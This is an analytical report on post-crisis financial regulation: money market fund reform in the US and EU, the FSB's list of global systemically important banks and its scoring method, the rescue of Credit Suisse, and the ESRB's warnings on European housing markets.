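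Schapiro joined the unanimous vote to put pressure on her own agency, whose commissioners she had failed to persuade. Others doubted that the council could do any better. A second law firm memo, Reed Smith's *FSOC and Money Market Fund Reform* (2012), was subtitled "A Path to Nowhere", and lawyers for the fund manager Federated Investors (2013) called the council's use of section 120 arbitrary.

### Did the threat move the SEC?

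The pressure on the SEC eventually had some effect. The SEC proposed its own reform in June 2013 and adopted it in July 2014 by three votes to two. From October 2016, prime funds for institutions such as companies and pension funds had to let their share price float. Funds for individuals and funds that held government debt could keep a fixed price of one dollar. The rule also let the boards of prime funds restrict withdrawals, as the industry had wanted. If a fund's weekly liquid assets (roughly, what it could turn into cash within a week) fell below 30 percent of its total assets, its board could charge departing investors a fee of up to 2 percent or suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days (regulators call this suspension a gate).

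The timing suggests that the council's pressure helped. The SEC was stuck in August 2012 but issued a proposal within seven months of the council's vote. Turnover at the SEC doesn't fully explain the change, because two of the three commissioners who had balked in 2012 voted for the 2014 rule. But they also had new evidence from a study that SEC staff published on 30 November 2012, which answered questions the three had raised. The council extended its own comment period to February 2013 partly to let the public consider the study, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Extends Comment Period for Proposed Recommendations* (2013). The 2014 package was also different, with a narrower floating-price requirement and gates.

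The legal threat was mild, since the SEC could have declined by letter. It never had to, because the council did not pursue the matter once the SEC acted, and never issued a final recommendation. Public embarrassment and the chance that the council would start designating fund companies instead probably influenced the SEC more. The pressure seems to have affected the timing of the SEC's rule more than its content. The rule left out both buffers and included the gates despite the council's doubts. Kara Stein, one of the two commissioners who voted against the rule, objected to the gates for much the same reason as the council.

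### March 2020

When the pandemic reached the markets, companies everywhere wanted cash at once. In two weeks of March 2020, investors withdrew roughly $100 billion from the prime funds open to institutions generally, about 30 percent of those funds' assets, even though the funds already had a floating price.

The gates appear to have made things worse, even though no American fund imposed one. Funds published their weekly liquid assets every day, so a corporate treasurer could see the figure nearing 30 percent and leave before the board gained the power to stop withdrawals. Managers were reluctant to use their liquid assets to meet withdrawals, because doing so brought the fund closer to that threshold. Economists at the Federal Reserve later concluded that the possibility of gates and fees had intensified the run, with heavier outflows from funds that had fewer liquid assets. Such funds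 are also riskier, so some of those investors would have left anyway. The FSB was more cautious in 2021. According to the European Commission's *Commission Notice on the interpretation and implementation of certain legal provisions* (2026), the FSB noted that rules of this kind may have encouraged investors to leave early, and that there is "some evidence" that they did so in March 2020.

On 18 March the Federal Reserve announced that it would lend to banks that bought assets from the funds, and the outflows eased soon after the lending began. This was the funds' second rescue, twelve years after the first. *Rethinking the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Saguato, 2022) lists them among the markets that required a strong public backstop in the pandemic. The council may still have helped that month. Dinwoodie cites Jay Clayton, then chair of the SEC, as saying that working relationships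 built in FSOC and similar groups made the response faster and more unified. Clayton was describing his own colleagues, but the claim is plausible.

In July 2023 the SEC abolished the gates and stopped tying fees to the 30 percent threshold. It raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets from 30 to 50 percent and required certain institutional funds to charge departing investors a fee when withdrawals are heavy. In the earlier example, departing investors would pay for the forced sales through such a fee. FSOC had taken up the subject again under Yellen, but it did not use section 120.

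### The same argument in Europe

The ESRB addressed its first recommendation on the funds, ESRB/2012/1, to the European Commission on 20 December 2012. The ESRB asked for a floating price for all money market funds, minimum holdings of liquid assets, clearer warnings to investors and better reporting. The Commission proposed a law in September 2013. Parliament and the member governments took until June 2017 to agree on one.

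That regulation only partly adopted the floating price. It let funds that hold public debt keep a constant price, and it created a "low volatility" fund, which may round its price as long as the true value stays within 0.2 percent. The fund in the example, at 99.6 cents, would have to stop rounding, but a fund at 99.85 cents could still pay out a full dollar. The regulation also copied an unfortunate part of the American design by requiring a low volatility fund's board to consider fees or gates when the fund's weekly liquid assets fall below 30 percent.

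Even so, the ESRB's *Compliance assessment of the implementation of the Recommendation* (2019) rated both the Commission's proposal and the final regulation "largely compliant", with scores of 0.85 and 0.89 out of 1. These scores were high in large part because the floating price, the most contested demand, counted for only 15 percent of the total. It scored 0.5 both times. The overall grade therefore obscured the fact that the fixed price had largely survived.

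After March 2020 the ESRB tried again. ESRB's *Recommendation on reform of money market funds* (2022), known as ESRB/2021/9 from the date of its adoption in December 2021, asked the Commission to propose:

- a floating price for the low volatility funds
- an end to the thresholds that lead to fees and gates
- higher holdings of liquid assets, including public debt
- at least one tool in every fund that charges investors for the cost of leaving
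- faster data sharing and EU-wide stress tests

The Commission had until the end of 2023 to act or explain. It met the request for a charging tool through a wider reform of investment funds, and turned down or put off nearly everything else. The ESRB's *Compliance report* (2025) rated the Commission "materially non-compliant", with a score of 0.19 out of 1.

The Commission and the ESRB disagree about substance as well as politics. The Commission argued that investors value low-volatility funds because they resemble deposits, and that a floating price would wipe out the market for them. The ESRB replied that this resemblance is what makes the funds dangerous. It conceded that a floating price would make them less attractive, but pointed to the United States, where prime funds for institutions survived the switch even though investors moved large sums into government funds.

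The deeper disagreement is over what March 2020 proved. The Commission regards it as a test that the European rules passed, since no EU fund had to suspend withdrawals or impose fees or gates. The ESRB objects that the Commission plays down how much central banks helped the funds indirectly by buying short-term company debt and accepting more bank debt as security for loans. The ESRB has the stronger argument, because a fund that stays open while a central bank supports its market hasn't shown that it could stay open alone. But nobody can know how the funds would have fared without that support, and the Commission can fairly say that its rules never failed.

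The money market fund sector had about €1.95 trillion in assets at the end of 2024. In January 2026 the European Parliament called for a reform in line with the ESRB's advice. The European Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) that most funds already hold more liquid assets than the law requires. In May it chose guidance over a new law. Its *New measures to enhance the EU’s money market funds framework* (2026) sets benchmarks for weekly liquid assets of 40 percent for funds with a stable price and 20 percent for the others, while the legal minimums stay at 30 and 15 percent. Under the guidance, supervisors should look more closely at a fund that drops below its benchmark.

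The guidance also partly meets the ESRB's request on thresholds. The European Commission explains that a fund whose liquid assets fall below 30 percent may use them without imposing a fee or a gate, provided that its board documents an assessment and works to restore the level. This leeway ends at 10 percent. The thresholds remain in the law, so anxious investors can still watch how close a fund is to them.

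### The FSB's menu and its peer review

In October 2021 the FSB published a set of policy options from which each country could choose to suit its own market. They fell into four groups: make departing investors pay the costs of leaving, give funds a way to absorb losses, remove thresholds and fixed prices that prompt early withdrawals, and require funds to hold more liquid assets. The FSB promised to check by the end of 2023 what its members had done, and to assess by 2026 whether those measures had worked, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Publishes Final Report With Policy Proposals* (2021).

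The check was a peer review of all members. In such a review, the FSB's secretariat sends a questionnaire and invites public comments. A team of officials from member authorities drafts a report, and a standing committee of members discusses it before publication. For the FSB's *Thematic Review on Money Market Fund Reforms* (2024), an official from Japan's Financial Services Agency led a team that included people from the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the European Commission, all of which had policies under review. The team knew the subject, but they relied mainly on what authorities reported about themselves and did not assess whether the measures worked.

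The team found uneven progress. Funds with a stable price held 82 percent of the world's $9 trillion in money market fund assets at the end of 2022, and no member reported abolishing such funds after 2021. Six members, including the United States, China and Japan, had raised or introduced minimum holdings of liquid assets. Only China had added a requirement to absorb losses. Twenty-one jurisdictions had tools for charging departing investors, usually at the fund manager's discretion, but the team collected no information on how managers used them. India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia saw weaknesses in their funds but did not think these could threaten financial stability.

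The review mainly recommended that members who had not yet done so examine their rules and adopt tools for the weaknesses they had identified. Members could easily meet this recommendation, and the review could not bind them to their plans. It counted the United Kingdom among the countries proposing higher minimums, and the British regulator had suggested 50 percent for weekly liquid assets. After most respondents questioned this, the regulator kept the existing minimums and settled on guidance of 40 and 20 percent, as International Adviser's *FCA proposes new rules for money market funds* reports. The European Commission chose the same figures.

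### Whether the advice was right

All three councils wanted money market funds to rely less on fixed prices, and the American experience only partly supports that advice. Institutional prime funds had floated their prices for more than three years before the run of March 2020, so floating did not remove investors' incentive to withdraw before others. It did make the problem smaller, because so many investors had moved into government funds, and far less money fled prime funds in 2020 than in 2008. But that move also meant companies and banks lost a source of short-term loans.

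FSOC's buffers remain largely untested, since only China has tried anything similar. They would probably have helped more in 2008 than in 2020. A buffer covers losses on bad debt, such as Lehman's in 2008. In March 2020 the funds mostly held sound debt that they could not sell quickly at a fair price. A 3 percent buffer would have covered some of the loss from selling it, but would not have supplied the cash to pay every investor who wanted to withdraw.

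FSOC's 2012 doubts about gates look well founded. The ESRB was less wary. In its 2012 recommendation, it asked for tools to handle a shortage of cash and gave temporary suspensions of withdrawals as an example. In 2021 it asked the European Commission to repeal the thresholds attached to them. The ESRB had neither asked for nor warned against a published 30 percent liquidity threshold, which caused much of the damage.

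Giving the councils more power would therefore have had mixed results. If FSOC had been able to overrule the SEC in 2012, it might have kept redemption gates out of the rules. But it might equally have chosen the first option on its own list, which was only a floating share price, and institutional investors would still have had a reason to withdraw before others in March 2020.

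## The list of global banks, a designation without legal force

The FSB has had more success with big banks than with money market funds. Every year since 2011 it has published a list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), which have to hold more capital than their competitors. The FSB cannot order any bank or government to comply. Yet its list has 29 banks, while FSOC, which has statutory authority, no longer designates any nonbank companies.

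The list grew out of the rescues of 2008. If lenders believe a government will never let a bank fail, they charge the bank less, and its managers can take more risk at the public's expense. The G20 leaders endorsed a plan at their Seoul summit in November 2010 to make such institutions better able to absorb losses, according to the Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers*. A year later the FSB published its first list.

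The Basel Committee designed the scoring method and checks the results each year. In October 2025 it approved that year's scores and sent them to the FSB (Basel Committee, 2025), which published the list in November.

### From a bank's share to its buffer

The Basel Committee's method measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. Unlike FSOC in its 2012 guidance, the committee never promised to assess vulnerability.

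A bank's score is the average of its scores in five categories: size, ties to other financial firms, how hard the bank would be to replace, complexity, and activity across borders. Each category has one to four indicators. For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and express the result in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. They then average the indicators within each category, giving some more weight than others in the replaceability category.

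The French bank Société Générale makes a convenient example. At the end of 2024 it had total exposures of €1,616 billion, according to the European Banking Authority's data in EBA's *End-2024 G-SII disclosure exercise* (2025). The sample total was €112,282 billion, as listed in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. The bank's share was therefore 1.44 percent, or 144 basis points. The same division for the other indicators gives these results:

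| Category | Société Générale's share of each indicator, in basis points | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures 144 | 144 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on financial firms 254; debts to financial firms 230; securities issued 142 | 209 |
| Substitutability | Payments 111; assets held for clients 125; underwriting 148; trading volume 77 | 116 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives 266; assets without a market price 341; securities held for trading or sale 250 | 285 |
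| Cross-border activity | Claims 242; liabilities 266 | 254 |

Société Générale's five category scores average 202. Any bank that scores at least 130 goes on the list, and a score between 130 and 229 puts it in the lowest of five groups, or buckets. Société Générale's shareholders must therefore provide an extra capital buffer equal to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, which are adjusted so that riskier loans count for more. The Italian bank UniCredit scores about 108 on the same calculation, so it is not on the list and has no such buffer.

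Supervisors can use their own judgement to move a bank out of the bucket the formula assigns. The Basel Committee also caps the substitutability score at 500 points, because it found in 2013 that this category influenced the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or the safekeeping of securities more than intended. A bank that handled most of the world's payments would therefore get at most 100 points from this category in the final average.

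Because scores are shares of a total, they don't reflect growth in the banking system as a whole. Total exposures in the sample rose from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024. A bank that grew at the same rate would have the same score and the same percentage buffer, though its failure would involve far larger sums. The buffer grows in euros with the bank's assets, but the scores cannot show whether large banks in general have become more dangerous.

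### The list of November 2026

The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026. It contains the same 29 banks as the year before, as Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports.

| Bucket | Score | Buffer | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
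| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, BNY, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto-Dominion, Wells Fargo |

Only two banks changed buckets. France's BNP Paribas moved up to a capital buffer of 2 percent and Japan's MUFG moved down to 1 percent, according to Walker (2026), in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*. A bank that moves up has about fourteen months to adjust, so BNP Paribas must meet the 2 percent buffer from January 2028. A reduction takes effect immediately unless the national regulator delays it.

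The top bucket is empty by design. It gives JPMorgan Chase a reason not to grow much further, because moving into it would raise the bank's buffer by a full percentage point instead of half a point. *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores* (Mok, 2026) reports that Chinese banks' combined scores passed those of American banks for the first time in 2026.

### Why countries comply

The list acquires legal force when a national regulator applies it. BNP Paribas (2024) told investors that the ACPR, the French banking supervisor, had placed it in bucket 2 in a letter dated 27 November 2024. This kept the bank's buffer at 1.5 percent. French and EU law oblige the bank to follow the ACPR, so the FSB needs no authority of its own.

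The United States goes further than the standard requires. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, a bank calculates its surcharge by both the Basel method and an American method, and the higher result applies. The American method gives weight to short-term borrowing from financial markets, the kind of funding that disappeared in 2008. It also multiplies a bank's figures by fixed coefficients instead of dividing them by a global total, so scores rise with inflation and economic growth. Six American banks now face a higher surcharge at home than under the Basel method, and Walker (2026) reports in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that the gap is the largest yet.

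The Federal Reserve has proposed to narrow this gap by adjusting the coefficients for past growth and inflation and updating them every year. It was preparing to adopt the final rule at the start of December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The change would bring American surcharges closer to the international minimum, and the FSB could not object, because its standard does not limit how far a country can exceed it.

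Peer pressure also plays a part, since the Basel Committee grades each country's rules against its standards. Markets add to the pressure. Investors, rating agencies and foreign supervisors all know which banks are on the list and what buffer each should have, so a country that ignored it would invite questions about its banks' safety. But self-interest probably matters more than either. The home government usually pays for the rescue of a big bank, so finance ministries wanted these banks to hold more capital anyway. Each government held back because it feared that foreign banks with less capital would take business from its own, and a common minimum largely removes that fear. Governments had less to gain from moving together on money market funds, which are mostly a domestic business.

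The formula makes the list easier to defend, too, because a bank can check its own score from published figures and see that the same thresholds apply to its rivals. MetLife, by contrast, could complain that FSOC had singled it out after a confidential review. The list also came after the banks' worst crisis in decades, when few politicians wanted to take their side.

### Debt that turns into capital

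Capital buffers make a bank less likely to fail. In November 2015 the FSB adopted a second requirement, total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC), for when a bank fails anyway. Banks on the list must have enough capital and long-term debt for the authorities to recapitalise them without public money. Regulators began phasing in the requirement on 1 January 2019, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The full minimum is 18 percent of risk-weighted assets or 6.75 percent of total exposures, whichever is greater, and banks must hold the capital buffers in addition.

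Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, €12 billion of equity and €10 billion of qualifying bonds. It loses €10 billion, leaving €2 billion of equity, and customers begin to withdraw their money. The authorities take control over a weekend and convert €8 billion of the bonds into shares. The bank opens on Monday with €10 billion of equity, most of it owned by the former bondholders. Its depositors and the other banks that trade with it lose nothing.

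This procedure, called a bail-in, is the usual plan for resolving a large bank. Bondholders must know the risk when they buy, so the bonds have to rank below deposits and ordinary debts. Each listed bank must also have a resolution plan, which supervisors from the main countries where it operates review together.

Countries have room to adjust TLAC, as they do with the buffers. In late 2025 American regulators relaxed the largest banks' leverage rule, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures without adjusting for risk. The leverage-based part of the American TLAC buffer now changes with that rule (Bonici, Gannon and Knight, 2025, *Federal Banking Agencies Finalize the eSLR Rule, With Some Adjustments*).

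### What the list has changed

The largest banks have much more capital than they did in 2008. In an April 2021 evaluation, the FSB found that the post-crisis reforms had made these banks more resilient and reduced expectations of a rescue, but that obstacles to resolving them remained. The FSB was judging its own policy, and capital requirements rose for all banks in these years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the list.

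Research by the Bank for International Settlements compares banks on the list with those outside it more directly. Those outside grew faster and took on more risk, and almost three quarters of them had raised their scores since 2013, according to Risk.net's article *As too-big-to-fail banks shrink, non-systemic firms play catch up*. We would expect this if the buffers discouraged banks from growing, but some of it is arithmetic, since when the biggest banks lose share, the others gain it even if they do nothing. Many of the biggest banks also had their own reasons to shrink after the crisis.

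The method also gave banks an easier way to lower their scores. Most of them report their figures as of 31 December, so a bank can cut back in December and expand again in January, which regulators call window dressing. Privately traded derivatives suit this practice because the method counts their face value, and banks can cancel offsetting contracts without changing their real risk much. The face value of these derivatives makes up one fifteenth of the score. To lower its score by one point, a bank would have to shed about €1.1 trillion of contracts by face value, against a sample total of €716 trillion. That can be worthwhile at a threshold. A bank with €400 billion of risk-weighted assets needs €2 billion less capital if it lowers its score from 230 to 229.

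Several studies suggest that banks do this. Markus Behn and colleagues found in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* that systemically important banks in Europe cut back a range of activities at the end of the year, and that banks with more to gain cut back more. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that large American banks reduced their derivatives in the fourth quarter. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that the Basel Committee's researchers attributed about half of the year-end contractions they observed to window dressing. Besides leaving the largest banks with less capital, the practice may make it harder for other firms to borrow or trade in late December, when those banks pull back together.

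In their *Joint Response to BCBS G-SIB Window Dressing Consultation* (2024), the derivatives association ISDA and two other industry groups told the Basel Committee that its concern about window dressing lacked a robust basis. Activity does tend to slow in December for other reasons, which is why the researchers attributed only half of the contraction to this practice. But three separate groups of researchers found the pattern, and banks have a clear incentive to produce it.

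The obvious remedy is to measure averages. Finadium's *Basel Committee consults on G-SIB window dressing* describes the Committee's proposal that banks report average values over the year. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on 16 October 2026 and opened a consultation on the whole scoring method. The American proposal also uses daily or monthly averages. It would cut the surcharge steps from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), so a bank would gain much less from falling just below a threshold. Regulators took more than a decade to close the gap that allowed window dressing, though any bank could see it in the published formula.

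### Credit Suisse, March 2023

Credit Suisse had been on the list from the beginning. In November 2022 the FSB put it in the lowest bucket, with a 1 percent buffer. Four months later it became the first bank on the list to collapse since the reforms.

Credit Suisse's main capital ratio was 14.1 percent at the end of 2022, well above what regulators required. But after years of scandals and losses, including about $5.5 billion lost on a single client, the investment firm Archegos, customers no longer trusted the bank and withdrew CHF 138 billion of deposits in the last quarter of 2022. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in California on 10 March 2023, investors began looking for the next weak bank. On 15 March Credit Suisse's largest shareholder ruled out putting in more money, and the withdrawals sped up.

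The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan under which they could have written off Credit Suisse's shares and converted more than CHF 50 billion of its bonds into new capital, much as in the example above. Instead, on Sunday 19 March, they arranged a takeover by UBS, the other big Swiss bank. The government used emergency powers to let the merger go ahead without a vote by either bank's shareholders and to guarantee up to CHF 100 billion of central bank loans to Credit Suisse. It also agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses on Credit Suisse's assets, after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion.

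Shareholders normally lose everything before any bondholder does, but Credit Suisse's shareholders received about CHF 3 billion in UBS shares. Holders of its Additional Tier 1 bonds, a riskier class, lost about CHF 16 billion, while the owners of the bonds meant for a bail-in lost nothing. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had lacked a sufficient legal basis for writing off the Additional Tier 1 bonds, and the regulator appealed.

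Swiss ministers argued that a bail-in would have been too dangerous that weekend. Markets were already nervous, nobody had ever tried the procedure on a bank of this size, and investors might have dumped the similar bonds of other banks. New capital also might not have stopped the withdrawals, because the bank's capital ratio was not why customers had left. These are serious reasons, but most of them would apply in any crisis bad enough to bring down a global bank, so authorities who avoid resolution whenever markets are nervous may never use it.

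The FSB reviewed the episode in *2023 Bank Failures* (October 2023) and concluded that the international framework for resolution was sound and that the Swiss had a workable alternative to the merger. But it also found that Switzerland needed emergency law because it had no permanent legal arrangement for lending public money to a bank in resolution, and that American securities law could complicate converting bonds held by investors in the United States. It found too that the authorities had prepared mainly for a bail-in, when they needed a wider choice of methods, including a sale. The FSB had helped write the framework it was defending, but its criticisms were specific and fairly awkward for its members.

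Even so, the buffers arguably helped. Credit Suisse still had about CHF 45 billion of shareholders' equity at the end of 2022, and UBS paid CHF 3 billion for it. The difference gave UBS plenty of room to write down bad assets. UBS gave up both guarantees in August 2023, and Swiss taxpayers lost nothing. UBS was also healthy enough to buy a large rival in a weekend, which few banks could have done in 2008. If either bank had held less capital, the government would probably have had to put in much more.

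The merger also left Switzerland with one very large bank instead of two. The FSB moved UBS up to bucket 2 in November 2023, where it remains. If UBS fails, no other Swiss bank will be big enough to take it over, so the country now relies more on the kind of resolution plan it chose not to use for Credit Suisse.

Credit Suisse also exposed a limit of the scoring method, which can reduce a bank's extra capital requirement as the bank gets weaker. Credit Suisse's clients were leaving and its business was shrinking, which tends to lower a bank's score. Ordinary supervisors are supposed to watch for weakness, and the Swiss supervisor had criticised Credit Suisse repeatedly, but it lacked the power to fine the bank.

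### The insurers' list

In July 2013 the FSB published a similar list of nine insurers: AIG, Allianz, Aviva, Axa, Generali, MetLife, Ping An, Prudential Financial and the British company Prudential plc. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which writes global standards for insurance, designed the scoring. Size counted for only 5 percent of the score, ties to other financial firms for 40 percent, and activities outside traditional insurance, such as AIG's credit default swaps, for 45 percent.

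Insurers objected that the idea came from banking. They rarely face anything like a run by depositors, and a failing insurer can usually stop selling policies and pay off the old ones over many years. Like those who wanted a high bar for designation in the United States, insurers preferred rules for risky activities to extra capital requirements for a few companies.

These arguments gradually prevailed. The IAIS had planned to apply an extra capital requirement from 2019, then postponed it until 2022, and it never took effect. The FSB published its last list in 2016 and suspended the exercise at the start of 2020, after the IAIS had adopted its Holistic Framework. Under it, supervisors collect data from a larger group of insurers, look for risky activities across the sector and use their ordinary powers against them. In December 2022 the FSB dropped the list for good.

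Critics reply that AIG was an insurer with a dangerous business attached, and that the scoring gave most weight to this kind of business. Some life insurance policies also let customers cash out early, which makes them more like deposits when interest rates rise. Life insurers have since invested heavily in private loans that are hard to sell, often through links with private equity firms. As in the United States, an approach based on activities depends on regulators acting, and outsiders no longer have a list to check them against. Insurers have the better argument on speed, since the supervisor of a troubled insurer normally has more time to act than the Swiss had with Credit Suisse.

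The FSB has kept a small part of the old system. It now publishes a list of insurers that must have resolution plans, according to the web page for its *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025), where it also affirms its use of the Holistic Framework. National authorities decide which insurers need a plan, and being listed does not trigger a capital buffer. The FSB also reserved the right to state publicly that a particular insurer is systemically important.

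### Asset managers

The plan for asset managers never produced a list. In January 2014 the FSB and the International Organization of Securities Commissions proposed to assess investment funds with more than $100 billion in assets. Nearly all funds of that size were American. In March 2015 the two bodies widened the proposal to cover companies that manage funds, such as BlackRock and Fidelity. In July 2015 the FSB paused the work until it had studied the risks of asset management activities, and it has not resumed it.

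The managers argued that they invest other people's money, so the fund's investors bear the loss if shares fall, and the manager owes them nothing beyond what the fund is worth. A separate custodian normally holds the assets, so clients can move to another manager if the first one fails. Funds close every year without disturbing markets. A capital buffer makes little sense for a fund that has promised no fixed payment. Designation would also raise costs for investors in the largest funds and push them towards smaller ones holding the same shares and bonds.

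This is a good answer to the fear that a manager might go bankrupt, but critics worried more about withdrawals. Many bond funds have the same weakness as money market funds, because investors can withdraw any day while the bonds may take weeks to sell. In March 2020, some bond funds also had to sell quickly.

But that danger depends on what a fund owns and how quickly its investors can withdraw their money. A $150 billion fund of large American companies' shares may be safer than a $5 billion fund of risky corporate loans, so a list of the largest funds would have missed much of the problem. In January 2017 the FSB instead issued recommendations on activities, including withdrawals, borrowing and securities lending. They apply to funds of every size, and as with money market funds, each country decides what to do about them.

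## The European housing warnings and the duty to act or explain

Anyone who receives a recommendation from the ESRB has a legal duty to act on it or explain why not, a duty that the FSB's recommendations on investment funds do not impose on countries. The ESRB has used this power most on housing. Between 2016 and 2022 it warned 18 European governments about their housing and mortgage markets, and it followed up with formal recommendations to eight of them.

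Mortgages can damage a financial system directly when many borrowers default while house prices are falling, because banks cannot recover their money by selling the homes. They can also damage it indirectly when borrowers who keep paying cut back on other spending, which hurts businesses and the banks that lend to them.

Regulators can respond with capital-based measures, which make banks hold more capital against mortgages, or with borrower-based measures, which limit the loans themselves. A loan-to-value cap of 80 percent, for example, lets the buyer of a €400,000 home borrow at most €320,000. A debt-service cap of 40 percent limits a household that earns €4,000 a month to €1,600 in monthly repayments. Borrower-based measures exist only under national law, so the EU cannot impose them. They are also harder to justify to voters, some of whom will no longer be able to buy a home.

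### From a warning to a reply

Articles 16 to 18 of the European Union's ESRB Regulation set out the procedure:

1. The ESRB identifies a significant risk to the financial system. It must then issue a warning and, where appropriate, a recommendation, which may call for new laws.
2. It sends the text to the recipient. This can be the EU as a whole, a member state, an EU or national supervisor, an authority that handles failing banks, or the ECB in its role as a bank supervisor. The European Commission can receive recommendations about EU law. The European Parliament and the member governments get a confidential copy.
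3. The General Board decides by a two-thirds vote whether to publish, and two thirds of the voting members must take part. The ESRB has to tell the member governments early enough for them to react, and recipients may publish a response.
4. Whoever receives a recommendation must act or explain by the deadline in the text.
5. If the ESRB finds the action or the excuse inadequate, it informs the recipient, the Parliament, the member governments and the relevant EU supervisors in confidence. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament may invite the ESRB's chair to present the finding, and the recipient may ask to join the discussion.

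A poor grade leads to no fine or court case. A warning is weaker still, because the duty to reply covers only recommendations. After a warning, the ESRB monitors whether the risk is being dealt with and considers a recommendation if it is not, according to its web page *Warnings*. The same rules apply to its warnings on other subjects, such as the general one in 2022 and one on AI in 2026.

Officials from the ESRB's member institutions grade the replies to its recommendations, but not their own authority's replies. The team that graded the German and Austrian replies in 2024 came from Portugal, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The Netherlands and Luxembourg had received housing recommendations in 2019, so their officials had some reason to be lenient.

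The assessors convert each grade into a number, from 1 for full compliance down to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 for lesser degrees of action. A recipient that did nothing also scores 1 if it explained itself well enough, and 0 if it did not. The ESRB's *Summary Compliance report* (2026), on a recommendation about cyberattacks, still uses this scale. The scale is faithful to the law, but it means that a government can be graded "fully compliant" after doing little.

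### Three rounds

| Adopted | Published | Warnings | Recommendations to single countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2016 | 28 November 2016 | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom | None |
| 27 June 2019 | 23 September 2019 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland, Norway | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden |
| 2 December 2021 | 11 February 2022 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | Austria, Germany |

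According to the ESRB's *A Review of Macroprudential Policy in the EU in 2016* (2017), the ESRB and the ECB began the first round by comparing risk indicators for every EU country from late 2015, then chose a group of "focus" countries to study in depth. The later rounds also covered Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The main indicators were fast growth in house prices, signs of overvaluation, household debt, growth in mortgage lending and looser lending standards. All the warnings concerned the medium term. In 2016 the ESRB saw no trouble coming soon, according to Fox News' *EU financial watchdog warns 8 countries on mortgage debt*.

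The ESRB also considered each country's existing measures, so a country with a risky housing market could avoid a warning or recommendation if these looked sufficient. Norway received no recommendation in the 2022 round, even though its housing risks were still high.

Most of the governments had taken some action before the ESRB wrote to them. Finland, for example, was already preparing a minimum risk weight for housing loans, which would make banks hold more capital against those loans. The Bank of Finland Bulletin judged the measures adopted there sufficient in the short term. The ESRB (2019) later reviewed the eight countries it had warned in 2016 and concluded that some measures needed adjusting or adding to. It also conceded that in several countries much of the problem lay in tax policy or a shortage of housing, which financial regulators cannot fix. This is perhaps why it had addressed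 the warnings to ministers.

The 2016 warnings did not achieve enough by the ESRB's own standard, since six of the eight countries warned received a recommendation in 2019. Austria received one in the next round, by which time the United Kingdom had left the EU. The 2019 warnings look more successful, since only Germany, out of the five countries warned that year, later received a recommendation. The ESRB decided that in the other four, either the risks were no longer material or existing policy was dealing with them.

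### Germany chose capital over caps

Germany had created a legal basis for borrower-based measures in 2017, two years before its warning, as the ESRB (2022) acknowledged in its recommendation. But German regulators had not used it, and the law did not provide for limits based on income. In December 2021 the ESRB asked Germany to do four things:

- cap loan-to-value ratios, by a binding rule or otherwise
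- make banks hold more capital against housing risk
- add income-based limits to the law
- monitor the market closely, and activate income-based limits if the data called for them

The German authorities acted during the ten weeks between the adoption of this recommendation and its publication. In January 2022 the financial supervisor, BaFin, publicly urged banks to be careful with mortgages, especially those that were large relative to the price of the home. By the time of publication, Germany and Austria had both announced new measures, according to the ESRB's press release (2022). But Euronews (2022) reported that day that the German finance minister, Christian Lindner, had pushed back against the loan-to-value cap.

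The capital measures took effect on 1 February 2023. BaFin imposed a 0.75 percent countercyclical buffer, which regulators raise in good times and can release in bad ones. It also added a 2 percent buffer for risks specific to housing, which it sized to cover losses from a crash such as a 30 percent fall in house prices with a sharp rise in unemployment. Together the two buffers kept about €23.9 billion of capital in German banks.

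Germany did not impose the cap. It told the ESRB that lending had become more cautious anyway, and figures from one mortgage broker supported this. The average new loan fell from 83 percent of a home's value in 2019 to 76 percent in the first half of 2022 and 73 percent in the second half. The main cause was higher interest rates. Banks asked buyers to put in more of their own money, and buyers did so to save on interest.

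The evidence on incomes was less comforting. A BaFin survey in mid-2022 found that repayments were taking a larger share of borrowers' income than before. But the survey's definitions were inconsistent, and the authorities argued that they could not justify income-based limits with such poor data. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, had launched a proper collection of mortgage data in September 2021, but the first figures arrived only in May 2023 and also had quality problems. Poor data was a weak excuse, because the ESRB had recommended closing gaps in real estate data in November 2016, on the same day as it issued its first housing warnings.

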